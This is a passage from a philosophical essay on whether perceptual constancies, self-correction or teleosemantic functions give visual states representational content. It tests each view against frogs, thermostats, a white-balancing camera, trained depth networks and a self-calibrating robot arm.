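Stable responses may also come from patterns already in the stimulation. Suppose two surfaces with red reflectances r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> lie side by side under a lamp of red strength L. The readings are r<sub>1</sub> × L and r<sub>2</sub> × L. Dividing one reading by the other cancels L, so the ratio is the same under every lamp. In 1994 Foster and Nascimento showed that such ratios between the responses of the eye's colour receptors could in principle support constancy for the relations between colours. A system could use these ratios without estimating the lamp's strength. An explanation of its constancy would then involve only the pattern of light at the sensor, and the system might be merely sensing, even by Burge's standards.

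Burge has two possible replies. A ratio of 2 shows that one surface reflects twice as much red light as the other, but not whether they are light or dark, so a system that assigns a definite shade needs a further rule, such as Gilchrist's. The ratio also compares the surfaces' reflectances correctly only if the same lamp lights both. It is misleading at the edge of a shadow, so a system that relies on it everywhere depends on an assumption about the world after all. These replies weaken the objection for colour but not for the fly.

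### Does the content explain anything?

The remaining objection from Ganson and colleagues targets the second step of Burge's argument. They grant for the sake of argument that states produced by constancies mean something, but question whether that meaning explains what the animal does. In a thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools. The bend turns on the furnace, and would do so whatever it indicated. The bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards suitable temperatures, is similar. If its environment changed so that its internal states indicated something else, it would go on reacting to them as before.

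Ganson and colleagues contrast the bacterium with an example in the spirit of the philosopher Fred Dretske, a rat that learns to follow white walls in a maze because they lead to food. If white walls stopped leading to food, the rat would eventually stop following them, so what its state indicates affects its behaviour. But many instinctive responses are as rigid as the bacterium's, even when a constancy helps trigger them. Ganson and colleagues conclude that a constancy is not enough to give content an explanatory role.

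By this test the camera fails, since it would apply the same rule in a world where most surfaces were red. The depth network fails as well once its weights are frozen, and a robot that keeps learning may pass. Burge's answer is that scientific theories of this kind of learning already assume that the animal can represent things, so representation cannot begin with learning. This is a good reply to Dretske's account of where representation begins. It does less to meet the objection, which only requires that a rigid response to a constant colour can be explained without mentioning whether the state was accurate. (Adams and Maher ask for more than flexible behaviour, namely that a system be able to correct its own errors.)

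Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, goes further and asks what the constancies are evidence of. As Springle reads him, Burge takes them to show that the visual system has the function of representing the world accurately. But its function might be to guide action, and might not include describing the world accurately. Engineers have built systems that work this way, using an approach called active vision. For example, a surveillance system can steer a camera to keep a suspect in view without identifying what it is following.

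Springle's evidence about people comes from experiments on size and shape. People asked how big a distant thing *looks* usually give a size somewhat below the real one, while people asked how big it really *is* give answers that are about right or too large. The philosopher Gary Hatfield points out that with complete constancy, the walls of a long corridor would not seem to converge. The psychologist Carl Granrud found that children learn to reason about the effects of distance between the ages of 5 and 10, and that before they can do this, their answers to the two questions do not differ. He concludes that adults and children have the same visual experience and that adults correct it by judgment. If he is right, vision alone does not recover the real size of distant things, and some of what looks like perceptual constancy results from thought.

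These findings are evidence against the idea that vision aims at complete constancy, but they do not show that visual states lack accuracy conditions. If a man 1.8 m tall looks 1.6 m tall from across a field, the experience seems inaccurate, and only a state with accuracy conditions can be inaccurate. The camera in the red room likewise produced a stable output that was always wrong.

Simpler animals are a better test, because they probably don't correct what they see by reasoning. Adams and Maher cite research showing that frogs snap at small nearby things and usually ignore large distant ones, even when both make equally small spots on the retina. So frogs respond to real size. But Springle, drawing on a survey by the philosopher Karen Neander, reports that the scientists who study frogs seldom say what a frog's nerve cells represent or call its states mistaken, though they do ask whether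 a response was appropriate. Springle therefore suggests that perceptions may be instructions instead of descriptions, and that an instruction is appropriate if carrying it out would meet one of the animal's needs.

How often scientists use a word is weak evidence of what their explanations require. Nobody can explain the frog's choices without mentioning the real size of its prey, but size could simply be a cause of the snapping, without any state that presents the prey as being that size. Burge's argument works only if the explanation needs that state as well as the cause, and the frog research does not obviously supply such a case. Springle's alternative gives no more reason than Burge's to attribute representation to the camera, because the camera has no needs for an instruction to serve.

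### What counts as a constancy?

Much of this dispute depends on how we define a constancy. In *The nature of perceptual constancies*, Schulte (2021) notes that Burge uses constancies to distinguish creatures that can represent from mindless ones. Schulte argues that we cannot settle the debate about this distinction without a clear and substantive account of what constancies are, and finds the standard definitions inadequate.

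The examples above support this. If a constancy is any stable response to one property under varying stimulation, the camera has one, but so does the gin drinker's sense of taste, and the border of representation falls far lower than Burge wants. A definition could instead require the system to separate influences that are mixed in the stimulation. That excludes the gin drinker's sense of taste but includes the camera, which separates the lamp's influence from that of the surfaces whenever the average surface is grey. It may also exclude distance, which Burge counts among the clearest examples of what animals perceive. Or a definition could require the stable response to be a *representation* of the property, as Burge's own wording does. Then constancies guarantee representation, but nobody can decide whether the camera has a constancy without first knowing whether it represents colours.

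*Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte 2022) also uses constancies, but to answer a different question. It defends the proposal that they explain why perceptions are about things in the outside world and not about the stimulation at the sensor, which is also among their causes. This proposal extends a theory of Neander's that bases content on causes and biological functions (Balthazar, *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*). Constancies have a smaller role here than in Burge's theory. They help to determine *what* a state represents, but the account also relies on the state's causes and functions. In the camera's case, constancy could then be a reason to say that the corrected readings are about the wall and not about the light on the chip, provided that something else makes them representations.

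## The view that a system must be able to correct its own errors

Adams and Maher suggest that a state is a representation only if it belongs to a system that can correct its own errors. They draw on Haugeland, who distinguished recognising a thing from merely responding to it. Someone who recognises a thing can get it wrong, whereas a mere response is neither right nor wrong, and we can describe it equally well as a response to any of several things. Adams and Maher think that constancy mechanisms on their own only respond, and they offer two arguments against Burge's view that constancies bring accuracy conditions with them.

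### A shiver can misfire too

Mammals shiver when their core temperature falls too low for normal metabolism. If shivering has the function of indicating such a drop, it misfires when an animal shivers without one. We can then distinguish whether the animal is shivering from whether the shiver indicates its temperature correctly. Yet shivering is a standard example of what Burge calls mere sensing, which has no accuracy conditions. So constancies can't get their content from the possibility of misfiring.

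One difference is how far away the indicated thing is. A shiver indicates a state of the animal's own body, while shape constancy indicates the shape of a table across the room. Adams and Maher ask why distance should matter. On their reconstruction, Burge's answer is that separating the world from what is local to the perceiver is like telling reality from appearance, and anything that can do that has states that are accurate or inaccurate.

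Some defenders of this view deny that the retinal image stands to the table as appearance stands to reality, because the image is just as real as the table. A camera's reading from a patch and the patch's reflectance are likewise both facts, so a rule that derives the reflectance from the reading does not correct an illusion. An image could be an appearance only if it presented things as being a certain way, and Burge himself denies that retinal images do this.

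Perhaps a state has content because the response stays the same while the image varies. Adams and Maher object that a cube's image changes shape as you walk round it, but a ball's image stays round. If variation were what gave a state content, seeing a cube would have content and seeing a ball would not, which is hard to believe.

They admit this case is not decisive, and Burge has a good answer to it. A flat disc facing you also produces a round image, so the visual system has to go beyond the image for the ball as well as for the cube. Formation principles overcome underdetermination, which doesn't require the image to vary. But Burge would then have to explain why a difficult inference creates a standard of accuracy when an easy one doesn't.

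The argument shows at most that either shivers and constancies both have content or neither does. Someone who thinks that a shiver represents a low temperature can accept the argument and attribute content to both. The argument also does not affect Burge's argument from vision science, which depends on what scientific explanations require, not on how far away anything is.

### Who does the correcting?

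In the second argument, Adams and Maher hold that a system has underived content only if it is originally answerable to a standard of accuracy (their word for "answerable" is "beholden"). A system is originally answerable to a standard if it can change its own behaviour in response to failing to meet it, and derivatively answerable if something else has to make the change. If Nat says that the window should be shut, the open window is derivatively answerable to his standard, because somebody has to shut it. If Nat tells himself that he should shut his mouth, he is originally answerable, because he can do it himself.

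Adams and Maher argue that constancy mechanisms do not meet this requirement by pointing to under-constancy, the tendency of these mechanisms, even when healthy, to fall systematically short of full constancy. Suppose a 2 m post stands 40 m away, and a viewer adjusts a second post, 10 m away, until the two look equally tall. A setting of 1.7 m would be a compromise between the true height and the 0.5 m that would match the image. Adams and Maher think Schulte goes too far in writing that frogs respond to the real size of objects and not to the size of the image on the retina, because size constancy achieves this only some of the time.

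The mechanism lacks representational content of its own because it can't respond to its errors. Making errors doesn't disqualify it, since any system that represents must be able to represent wrongly. But if it makes the far post, which is 2 m tall, look 1.7 m tall today, it will do the same tomorrow, because nothing in it registers the missing 30 cm. Someone or something else has to correct the error, so the mechanism is held to a standard of accuracy only through that other person or system.

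The view requires that a system be able to correct its errors, not that it actually correct them. A system can be wrong without noticing, and an error that is never corrected is still an error. Adams and Maher even agree with Burge that a misrepresentation may have no practical consequences.

A state that is derivatively answerable to accuracy may not have derived content. A secret signal has derived content because the people who agreed on it already have thoughts. But whatever corrects a mechanism need not have thoughts. Natural selection changed the vision of frogs over many generations, and it has no content that a frog's states could inherit. Adams and Maher may still be right that a constancy mechanism has no content of its own, but they need another reason, because a mechanism can depend on outside correction without getting its content from whatever corrects it.

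### Errors that a system can detect

In *Interaction and Representation*, the philosopher Mark Bickhard requires that a system be able to detect its own representational errors, a condition he calls system-detectable error. He argues that if only an observer can tell that a state is wrong, then the state is right or wrong only for the observer. If a frog snaps at a pebble, for example, someone who knows how frogs evolved can call this a mistake, but the frog can't compare its present state with the history of its species.

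The frog can still find out that something has gone wrong, and Bickhard's own theory describes how. When the frog sees something small nearby, its nervous system indicates that a routine of flicking the tongue and eating is available, and indicates the internal state in which this routine should end. The routine will end in that state only if conditions outside the frog are right, for instance if the small thing is edible. If the expected state does not follow, the indication was false, and its failure is an event inside the frog that can influence what the frog does next. The routine and the expected state are both inside the frog, so the theory does not assume the representation of flies that it is meant to explain.

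Bickhard argues that learning to represent depends on errors that make a difference to the system, because it can't improve in response to any others. But on his theory, representations have rather little content. The frog represents something like "tongue-flicking will work here", which is much less specific than "there is a fly five centimetres away". He tries to build richer content from networks of such indications. A child can look at a toy block, handle it, throw it or chew it, and can get from any of these actions back to the others. This network of possibilities survives when the child moves the block, but not when someone burns it. It is much harder to see how such a network could represent a particular distance or shade of red.

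### Is the training loop part of the system?

The white-balancing camera fails both Adams and Maher's test and Bickhard's. When its three averages differ, it changes the gains until they match. But in the room full of red furniture, making the averages match is the mistake, and the camera cannot detect this.

The trained depth network also fails this requirement once its weights are frozen. During training, its errors led to changes in the weights, but whether the network was correcting itself depends on whether the training loop was part of it.

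In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard argues that training doesn't give a network content of its own, because the network acquires only a correspondence between its activity and certain kinds of input. Correspondences are everywhere, and only an observer knows that this one exists and what the activity corresponds to. This is a strong objection to the view that correspondence alone is enough for content, but it doesn't settle whether a larger system that includes the training loop can detect its own errors.

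Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, take a broader view of what can belong to a system, defending the idea that a mind can include things outside the body. Their main example is Otto, a character whom the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers invented. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook. In Adams and Maher's version, the notebook gives the address of the Museum of Modern Art as 11 East 53rd Street. Otto goes there and finds no museum, so he telephones, then changes "East" to "West". They conclude that Otto and the notebook together form a system that corrects itself. Close coupling alone is not enough, since a bungee jumper and the cord are closely coupled but nothing on the cord represents anything.

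During training, the network and the training algorithm are at least as closely coupled as Otto and his notebook. For every batch of images, the network's outputs determine the loss, and the loss determines how the weights change. So there is a fair case for treating the network and the algorithm as one system that corrects its own distances.

But the training loop can't check whether its targets are correct. It would lower the loss just as well if the engineers had supplied distances that put every wall twice as far away as it was. The same kind of loop trained Afifi and colleagues' second white-balance network to match a photographer's taste. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher require three levels of self-criticism. A system must reject items that turn out to be false, as Otto does with the address. It must revise its rules when they keep leading it astray, as Otto might if the notes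 he wrote while drunk kept turning out wrong. And it must be able to abandon its whole approach, as Copernicus abandoned Ptolemy's astronomy. The training loop reaches the first level at best. Adams and Maher also deny that a calculator has underived content, even though it handles symbols in ways that suit their meanings.

Engineers revise the loss function and replace bad measurements. If they count as part of the system, it meets the requirement to correct its own errors. But the system then includes people whose thoughts already have content, and the network's content may just come from theirs.

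Freezing the weights doesn't change their values, so the same photograph produces the same map of distances just before and just after. Oddly, on this view, a wrong distance might count as an inaccuracy of the larger system before the weights are frozen, but only as a wrong reading, like a thermometer's, afterwards. Adams and Maher could accept this. Similarly, if someone tears a page out of Otto's notebook, the ink stays the same, but Otto can no longer correct the address.

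### A robot that corrects its own camera

The learning robot has a better claim to correct itself, and a recent system corrects errors in its own vision. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose AI model that controls a robot arm by writing and running code. To reach for what its cameras show, the robot needs a calibration, a set of numbers that relate positions in an image to positions around the arm. If the calibration places the camera 3 cm too far to the left, the robot will place everything in the image 3 cm too far to the left as well.

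The physical robot's calibration was imperfect. When a movement missed its target, the system compared the gripper's position in the images with the position it had commanded. It attributed the difference to the calibration, corrected it, and used the corrected version for the rest of the episode. In one episode, while the robot was putting cups in a drawer, the gripper did not line up with the drawer's knob. The system closed the gripper to measure the offset, then shifted its commands by 3.5 cm. Its written reasoning included "This 3cm offset may matter for later grasps too".

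This is closer to what Adams and Maher ask for than a robot that learns to grasp a can by moving differently. The correction changes how the robot works out position from an image, so if it is right, the robot's later estimates of where the cups are will also be more accurate. The AI model's weights stay fixed, and the correction is in the code and records of the current episode. This is not an objection according to the reasoning about Otto, because nobody expects his notebook to correct itself.

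However, a system cannot tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. In one simulated episode, the arm stopped short of where the system had sent it. The system eventually concluded that a shelf outside the cameras' view was in the way, so changing the calibration would have been a mistake. In another simulation, the researchers withheld the calibration altogether. The system photographed the scene from several known positions of the gripper and calculated where on the gripper the camera must be. Its first answer put the camera 2.8 m away along the gripper's axis. It traced this error to a lack of tilted views, took two, and repeated the calculation with all seven views. No grasp had yet failed, so a system can detect a visual error before acting on it.

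A defender of derived content can reply that the model learned what calibration is from human writing. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes self-correction that involves no such explanation in words. Its model has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a predictor, which calculates how those numbers will change after an action. In simulated tasks such as pushing a block or finding a way through a maze, the model takes an action and encodes the new image. It then slightly changes some of the weights in both parts to reduce the gap between the prediction and the new encoding, without a person supplying the right answer. With one planning method, the model succeeded in 53.3% of attempts in unfamiliar mazes when its weights were frozen. Updating the last layers of both parts raised this to 66.0%, and updating the predictor's first layer instead of its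 last raised it to 78.7%.

Here the visual network itself changes in response to its errors, but the errors are differences between a prediction and the model's own encoding of the next image. A model that encoded every image identically would never produce such an error and would be useless. To prevent this, the researchers hold the new encoding fixed as the target while they calculate each update.

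Wang and colleagues also turned the adapted model's predictions back into pictures. A red block sometimes came out grey, the colour of the block in training, and an unfamiliar shape sometimes came out as a similar familiar one. However, the program that drew the pictures had learned from the model's original states, so it may have been unable to draw unfamiliar colours or shapes. The model can therefore plan better after correcting itself even when there is no clear evidence that it represents the block more accurately.

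### Frogs, monkeys and thermostats

If representation requires self-correction, simple animals may not perceive. Adams and Maher's claim is about constancy mechanisms on their own, which they think are often parts of larger systems that do represent. A bee that stops visiting flowers of a certain colour when they have no nectar may be such a system. But under the requirement, an animal with completely fixed visual responses would not perceive anything, however good its constancies were. Burge would regard that as a reason to reject the requirement.

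Bickhard's condition is easier to meet. A frog meets it if failing to get food can affect what it does next. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard discusses a bacterium that keeps swimming while the sugar around it increases and tumbles when the sugar decreases. He holds that starting any such activity presupposes that it suits the current conditions, and that this presupposition is already content about the environment. Anyone who denies that bacteria represent will think his condition is too weak.

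Adams and Maher offer the example of vervet monkeys in reply to Burge's suggestion that the only alternative to his theory is an over-intellectual one, on which perceivers must be able to think about when their perceptions would be accurate. Vervet troops have different alarm calls for different kinds of threat, and they escape in a different way in response to each call. Vervets are born with a tendency to make these calls, but some evidence suggests that adults punish infants for wrong calls and reward them for right ones. If so, a vervet's visual experiences might be originally answerable to accuracy because they are part of a social system that corrects itself. Other researchers have reservations about the evidence, and Adams and Maher leave the question open.

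Even if the evidence holds up, punishment might affect when an infant calls but not what it sees. The example also makes it harder to dismiss the training loop, because the adults correct the infant from outside, by a standard it did not choose, much as the measured distances correct a network. Unlike the frozen network, the infant does its own learning and can go on learning. But that difference doesn't exclude a network that keeps changing its weights while in use, as Wang and colleagues' model does within each episode.

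A thermostat raises the opposite worry, that the test is too easy to pass, because it responds to a failure by turning on the furnace when the room is too cold. But the failure is that the room is below the set temperature, say 20 °C, not that the thermostat has misread it. If the sensor reads 2 °C too high, the thermostat will hold the room at 18 °C, and nothing in it will respond to the false reading.

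A better thermostat would be easy to build, with three sensors that it compares, recalibrating any that disagrees with the other two. This device can change its own readings when they are inaccurate, so it meets the definition of original answerability, but hardly anyone would say that it perceives the temperature. Adams and Maher can exclude it by requiring all three levels of self-criticism, but that would also exclude frogs, bees, and probably vervets.

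Bickhard's later account gives another reason to exclude the three-sensor thermostat. On this account, standards arise in systems that help to keep themselves going. A candle flame does this in a simple way, by staying hot enough to vaporise wax and drawing in fresh oxygen. A bacterium does more, because it adjusts its behaviour when conditions change. It needs sugar to survive, so swimming away from sugar is a failure for the bacterium itself. The thermostat will last just as long if its sensors disagree. The robot arm will also last just as long if it misses a drawer knob, which matters only to the people who want the cups put away. If Bickhard's condition is right, a robot that corrects its own camera still has no standard of its own.

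## The view that functions from selection and learning give content

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain content by functions that nobody has to assign, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. On these theories, a visual state can be wrong in roughly the way that a heart fails when it stops pumping. The system's history sets the standard for error, so the system does not have to meet Bickhard's or Adams and Maher's requirement that it detect or correct its own errors.

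### How a function makes error possible

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with a relation he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, given R and suitable background conditions, the probability of C is 1. Indication cannot be mistaken, because if R occurs without C, R does not indicate C on that occasion. In the same way, the dinosaur fossil could not indicate a larger bone than the one that made it.

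A weaker relation has the same limitation. *Perceptual Experience* (Hill 2022) describes a notion of information on which R carries information about C if R makes C more probable. Beavers slap their tails on the water to warn of danger, but they often do so when nothing threatens them. If there is danger 2% of the time overall but 20% of the time when a beaver slaps, the slap carries information about danger. But a slap when there is no danger carries the same information, and nothing in this relation makes it an error.

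It also doesn't help to suppose that a state represents whatever causes it, because anything that caused an apparent error would then be part of what the state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If her belief represents whatever causes beliefs of that type, it represents a cat *or a small fox*, and so it is true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

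Functions solve the problem of misrepresentation because a thing can have a function without performing it. Hill points out that a kidney too damaged to remove waste from the blood still has that function, and that a broken fuel gauge still has the function of carrying information about the fuel. If a state with the function of indicating C occurs without C, teleosemantics counts this failure as misrepresentation.

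The gauge gets its function from the people who made it, so its content is derived. To explain underived content, most teleosemanticists appeal to history instead. On their account, a thing's function is the past effect that led natural selection, or a similar process, to preserve things of its type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump because pumping is what helped animals with hearts survive. A claim about function in this sense is a claim about the past and doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

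### What does the frog's state represent?

Small, dark, moving things trigger a state in a frog's visual system that makes the frog flick its tongue at them. Teleosemanticists agree that this state has a function, but they disagree about what it represents.

Ruth Millikan's answer depends on how the frog uses the state. She thinks of a representation as a message from a producer, here the frog's visual system, to a consumer, here the mechanism that catches prey. The state represents the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that led selection to preserve it. Catching prey kept frogs alive only when the prey was edible, so the state represents that there is frog food at that place and time. The state must have matched the presence of food often enough for frogs to benefit, but it does not have to be reliable.

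For Karen Neander, what a visual state represents depends on what the visual system has the function of responding to, in the sense of being affected by it. Food value has no effect on a frog's eye. Research on toads supports this point. According to Balthazar, T5(2) cells in a toad's midbrain become active when a worm passes, but also when a cardboard strip of the right size moves lengthwise. They stay inactive when food lacks these features. On Neander's theory, the frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving.

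The two theories count different things as errors:

| What the frog snaps at | Content on Millikan's theory: frog food | Content on Neander's theory: something small, dark and moving |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Accurate | Accurate |
| A moving black pellet | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| An experimenter's hand, after damage to the frog's brain | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

The philosopher Paul Pietroski argues against Millikan's answer with an imaginary creature, the kimu. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that red things cause and that they enjoy being in. The mutants climb the nearest hill every dawn to look at the red sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf, since that is what kept the kimu alive, and Millikan accepts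 this. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would happily walk up to it. Millikan can reply that they misrepresent the place as free of snorf, but it is strange to attribute a thought about snorf to animals that could not recognise one. Neander's theory gives the more natural description, that the state represents red.

Dretske and Nicholas Shea matter here mainly for their views on where functions come from. Dretske emphasised learning. On his account, an animal has an internal structure that happens to indicate some condition, and a movement that benefits the animal when that condition holds. Learning connects the two because the structure indicates the condition, and this gives the structure the function of indicating it. For a time Dretske held that nothing could misrepresent without learning, which would mean that inborn visual responses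 are never wrong. He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, but he still thought that content explains behaviour only where an animal has learned.

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) presents a broader theory, based on three features that usually occur together in nature. First, the system must produce some outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also closes them when the light changes just passes. Second, something must have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, the individual's learning or the outcome's contribution to the individual's survival. Third, the parts of the system must stand in relations to the environment that the system can exploit, such as a correlation between an internal state and the distance of an object.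 Shea's theory is the easiest of the four to apply to machines, because biology enters its conditions only as one source of stability among others.

### The fly or the spot on the retina

Both answers about the frog assume that its state is about something outside the frog. But the fly affects the state only through a small dark spot that moves across the retina. Selection favoured frogs whose state followed flies, and therefore also frogs whose state followed such spots, since that is how the state follows flies. If the state represents the spot, a frog that snaps at a large thing far away has made no visual error, because the spot is there. The question of whether the state represents the spot or something outside the frog is called the distality problem.

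Millikan answers directly that retinal images don't feed frogs. The problem is harder for theories that start from what the visual system responds to. Dretske illustrated it with ocean bacteria that die in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them line up with magnetic north, which directs them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them makes them swim up and die. This looks like a mistake about where the oxygen is, but if the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly. Adding a light sensor would not help, because the bacteria's state could then indicate "this field or this light".

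Dretske's solution was to appeal to learning. Garson illustrates it in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or sound and can learn new signs of them, such as a smell. Because the rat can always learn more signs, no fixed list of stimuli describes what its state responds to over time, and only the snake stays the same.

Neander proposed a different solution. The frog's visual system responds to spots as a means of responding to flies, but not vice versa, so on her view the state represents the fly. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that this does not solve the problem. He imagines an insect that turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that need potassium and so have evolved to catch only the red insects. These toads respond to redness as a means of responding to potassium, so by Neander's rule they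 should see the potassium, although she wanted to limit what animals see to surface properties.

Schulte's own solution begins with constancy. A toad's T5(2) cells respond in the same way to an object 1 cm tall whether its image covers 2° of the toad's visual field, when it is about 29 cm away, or 32°, when it is less than 2 cm away. Whenever the cells do what selection favoured them for, an object of the right size is present, but the retinal pattern varies. One could still say that the cells represent a very long list of retinal patterns, joined by "or". Schulte therefore adds that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the one least like such a list. If two causes are equally natural, as redness and potassium are for the imaginary toads, the state represents the more immediate one, which in their case is redness.

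Garson makes three objections. First, constancy is only one way for many different stimuli to lead to the same internal state. Dretske's argument covers every such case, including a snake detector that combines sight and sound, and Schulte gives no reason to restrict it to constancy. Second, the preference for natural causes is ad hoc, although Garson thinks it gives the right answers. Third, the choice between redness and potassium has nothing to do with distality, since both are properties of the insect.

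The first objection is fair if we want one theory for every kind of representation, but Schulte's theory was meant to cover only perception. The second seems too harsh. If someone gets the same rash after eating prawn soup, prawn curry and prawn salad, a doctor will suspect the prawns rather than list the three dishes as causes. People generally prefer a single common cause to a list when they explain things well, and Schulte did not invent this preference to rescue his theory.

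In his 2022 reply, Schulte argues that Garson's criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative faces two problems, one empirical and the other about changing functions. The first could arise because many inborn visual responses may be unable to recruit new triggers, in which case Dretske's solution gives them no content about the outside world. The second could arise because, if the rat's state gains a new function whenever the rat learns a new sign, its function at any one moment may still concern a finite list of stimuli. Garson's earlier paper answers the second problem by proposing that the rat's detector has the function of responding to whatever stimuli learning recruits, but that function is still described in terms of stimuli rather than snakes.

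### The camera's corrected reading

Schulte's argument about toads seems to carry over to the white-balancing camera. The reddish patch gave a red reading of 0.6 in white light and 0.84 under the warm lamp, and its corrected reading was 0.6 both times. The raw reading changed with the light, but the patch's reflectance stayed the same. So if the corrected reading represents anything, it seems to represent the reflectance.

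However, the two cases also share a quantity at the sensor, which is the patch's red reading multiplied by the scene's average green reading and divided by the scene's average red reading. It is 0.84 × 0.4 ÷ 0.56 = 0.6 under the warm lamp and 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 0.6 in white light. This quantity describes the pattern of light at the sensor, can be stated in one short formula, and matches the camera's corrected reading in every scene. Balthazar raises this kind of objection to Schulte about human vision, arguing that colour constancy still leaves a proximal stimulus that is present in every normal case, so the content of colour experience remains indeterminate.

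The choice determines whether the camera made an error when it rendered the white paper pale blue-green in the room full of red furniture. The corrected reading is wrong if it represents the paper's reflectance, but right, as it always is, if it represents the quantity on the chip. If both are equally natural causes, Schulte's rule selects the quantity on the chip because it is more immediate, and the camera's clearest error no longer counts as one.

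A more basic obstacle is that constancy helps to determine what a state represents only if the state has a function of the right kind, and programmers wrote the grey-world rule. The camera meets some of Shea's criteria, since it produces its outcome robustly and exploits a real regularity in the colours of scenes, but neither natural selection nor learning has stabilised what it does. Millikan allows functions to come from the selection of cultural items, and manufacturers copy rules that sell, so the market might have given the rule a function. But buyers choose cameras for pictures they like, which are often not the most neutral, so that function would be to please people, and it would depend on preferences that already have content.

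### Is training a selection process?

Training is a more promising source of functions than programming because it changes a network in response to the network's results. Whether this counts as selection depends on the details.

Natural selection requires a population of variants, some of which leave more descendants than others. Ordinary training uses gradient descent to adjust a single set of weights. For example, a network might have a single weight of 2, which it multiplies by a visual cue, also worth 2 in this image, to estimate a distance of 4 m. If the measured distance is 6 m, the squared error is 4. The algorithm calculates that a larger weight would reduce the error and raises the weight to 2.4, which gives 4.8 m and a squared error of 1.44. The new weight never competed with other variants. The algorithm also set the new weight before that weight had produced any distance estimate,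 whereas hearts were selected because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood.

So gradient descent is not selection in the strict sense, but it fits the idea behind historical theories of function quite well. That idea is that a thing has a function when its effects help to explain why it is there. As training continues, weights that lead to large errors change a lot and weights that lead to small errors mostly stay as they are. The final weights are there partly because similar weights produced small errors. Garson has argued in other work that selection should include cases in which some things last longer than others without being copied, so that the strengthening and weakening of connections in a brain would qualify. If that qualifies, it is hard to see why gradient descent would not. Shea's theory avoids the question because it counts learning from feedback as a source of functions whether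 or not learning is a kind of selection.

A function of the whole network does not automatically give content to each of its parts. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, ask what it would take to show that a network's internal states represent anything in the philosophers' sense. They criticize the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that different networks come to share internal representations as they grow because they all approximate the structure of one reality. The evidence for it is that large networks tend to treat the same inputs as similar. Landau and Keren reply that this agreement cannot show what a state represents, because it cannot distinguish correct cases from errors or noise. They also cite work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the agreement disappears after correcting for chance matches, which are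 more common in larger networks. They think researchers need to pick out particular internal states, explain how these contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their causal role in the network. A teleosemanticist needs to know much the same things.

### Does it matter who chose the targets?

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) is the most developed case for applying such theories to AI. Cappelen and Dever imagine that Lucie applies for a mortgage and a network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, which is too low. She asks why the number 550 on the screen is an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's 10 layers and roughly 150,000 connections, but these don't answer her question. The training history is more relevant. Programmers gave SmartCredit millions of old cases and adjusted it until its outputs came close to the scores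 that human assessors had given. With different training data, the same program could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation or favourite films.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should explain the content of AI systems externalistically, by their relations to things outside them, such as their causal history. But they think existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings. In Saul Kripke's theory, for example, a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to an occasion when someone gave the person that name, and networks don't take part in naming ceremonies. Cappelen and Dever propose to keep the general pattern of such theories without the human details. SmartCredit's outputs would then be about credit risk because of the history that produced them. To explain how a system applies a description to a person, they appeal to the kind of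 functions that teleosemantics uses.

This is a good argument against the view that only a human history can fix content, but it gives less support to the claim that the content is underived. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing between ways of abstracting by "interpreter-centric knowledge-maximization", a principle that favours assignments of content from which interpreters can learn the most. If the interpreters' knowledge helps to determine what SmartCredit's output means, the output's content depends on minds that already have content.

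A teleosemanticist can try to explain a network's content without appealing to interpreters. One objection is that engineers chose the loss and the targets, so the network's function comes from their intentions, just as a fuel gauge's does. But someone's choice can cause a function without being part of what the function consists in. Suppose a breeder of racing pigeons lets only the fastest birds mate. Their descendants' sense of direction has the function of getting them home because birds that found their way home had offspring and the others did not. This explanation doesn't mention what the breeder was thinking. Similarly, if a file of photographs and laser-measured distances had come together by accident, training on it would produce the same depth-estimating network, for the same reasons. The engineers' choices explain why the training took place, but we need not mention their thoughts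 to explain what the weights do.

What the targets are matters more than who chose them. SmartCredit's targets are human judgments. If the assessors were biased against people from a certain district, SmartCredit's training rewarded it for the same bias. The training alone therefore gives SmartCredit the function of matching the assessors' judgments. To say that it has the function of assessing creditworthiness, we have to appeal to what the assessors were trying to do. The same is true of Afifi and colleagues' second white-balance network, which they trained on a photographer's choices.

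The depth network's targets come from an instrument, so they don't depend on anyone's judgment in the same way. But suppose the laser scanner reads 10% too long. The trained network then outputs 5.5 m for a wall 5 m away, and such outputs counted as correct during training. We could say that the network represents distance and is always wrong, or that it represents what the scanner would have read and is right. This is a new form of the distality problem, with the recorded number in place of the retinal image. Millikan could say that retinal images don't feed frogs, but matching the recorded numbers is what counts as success in supervised training (training on examples with the right answers attached).

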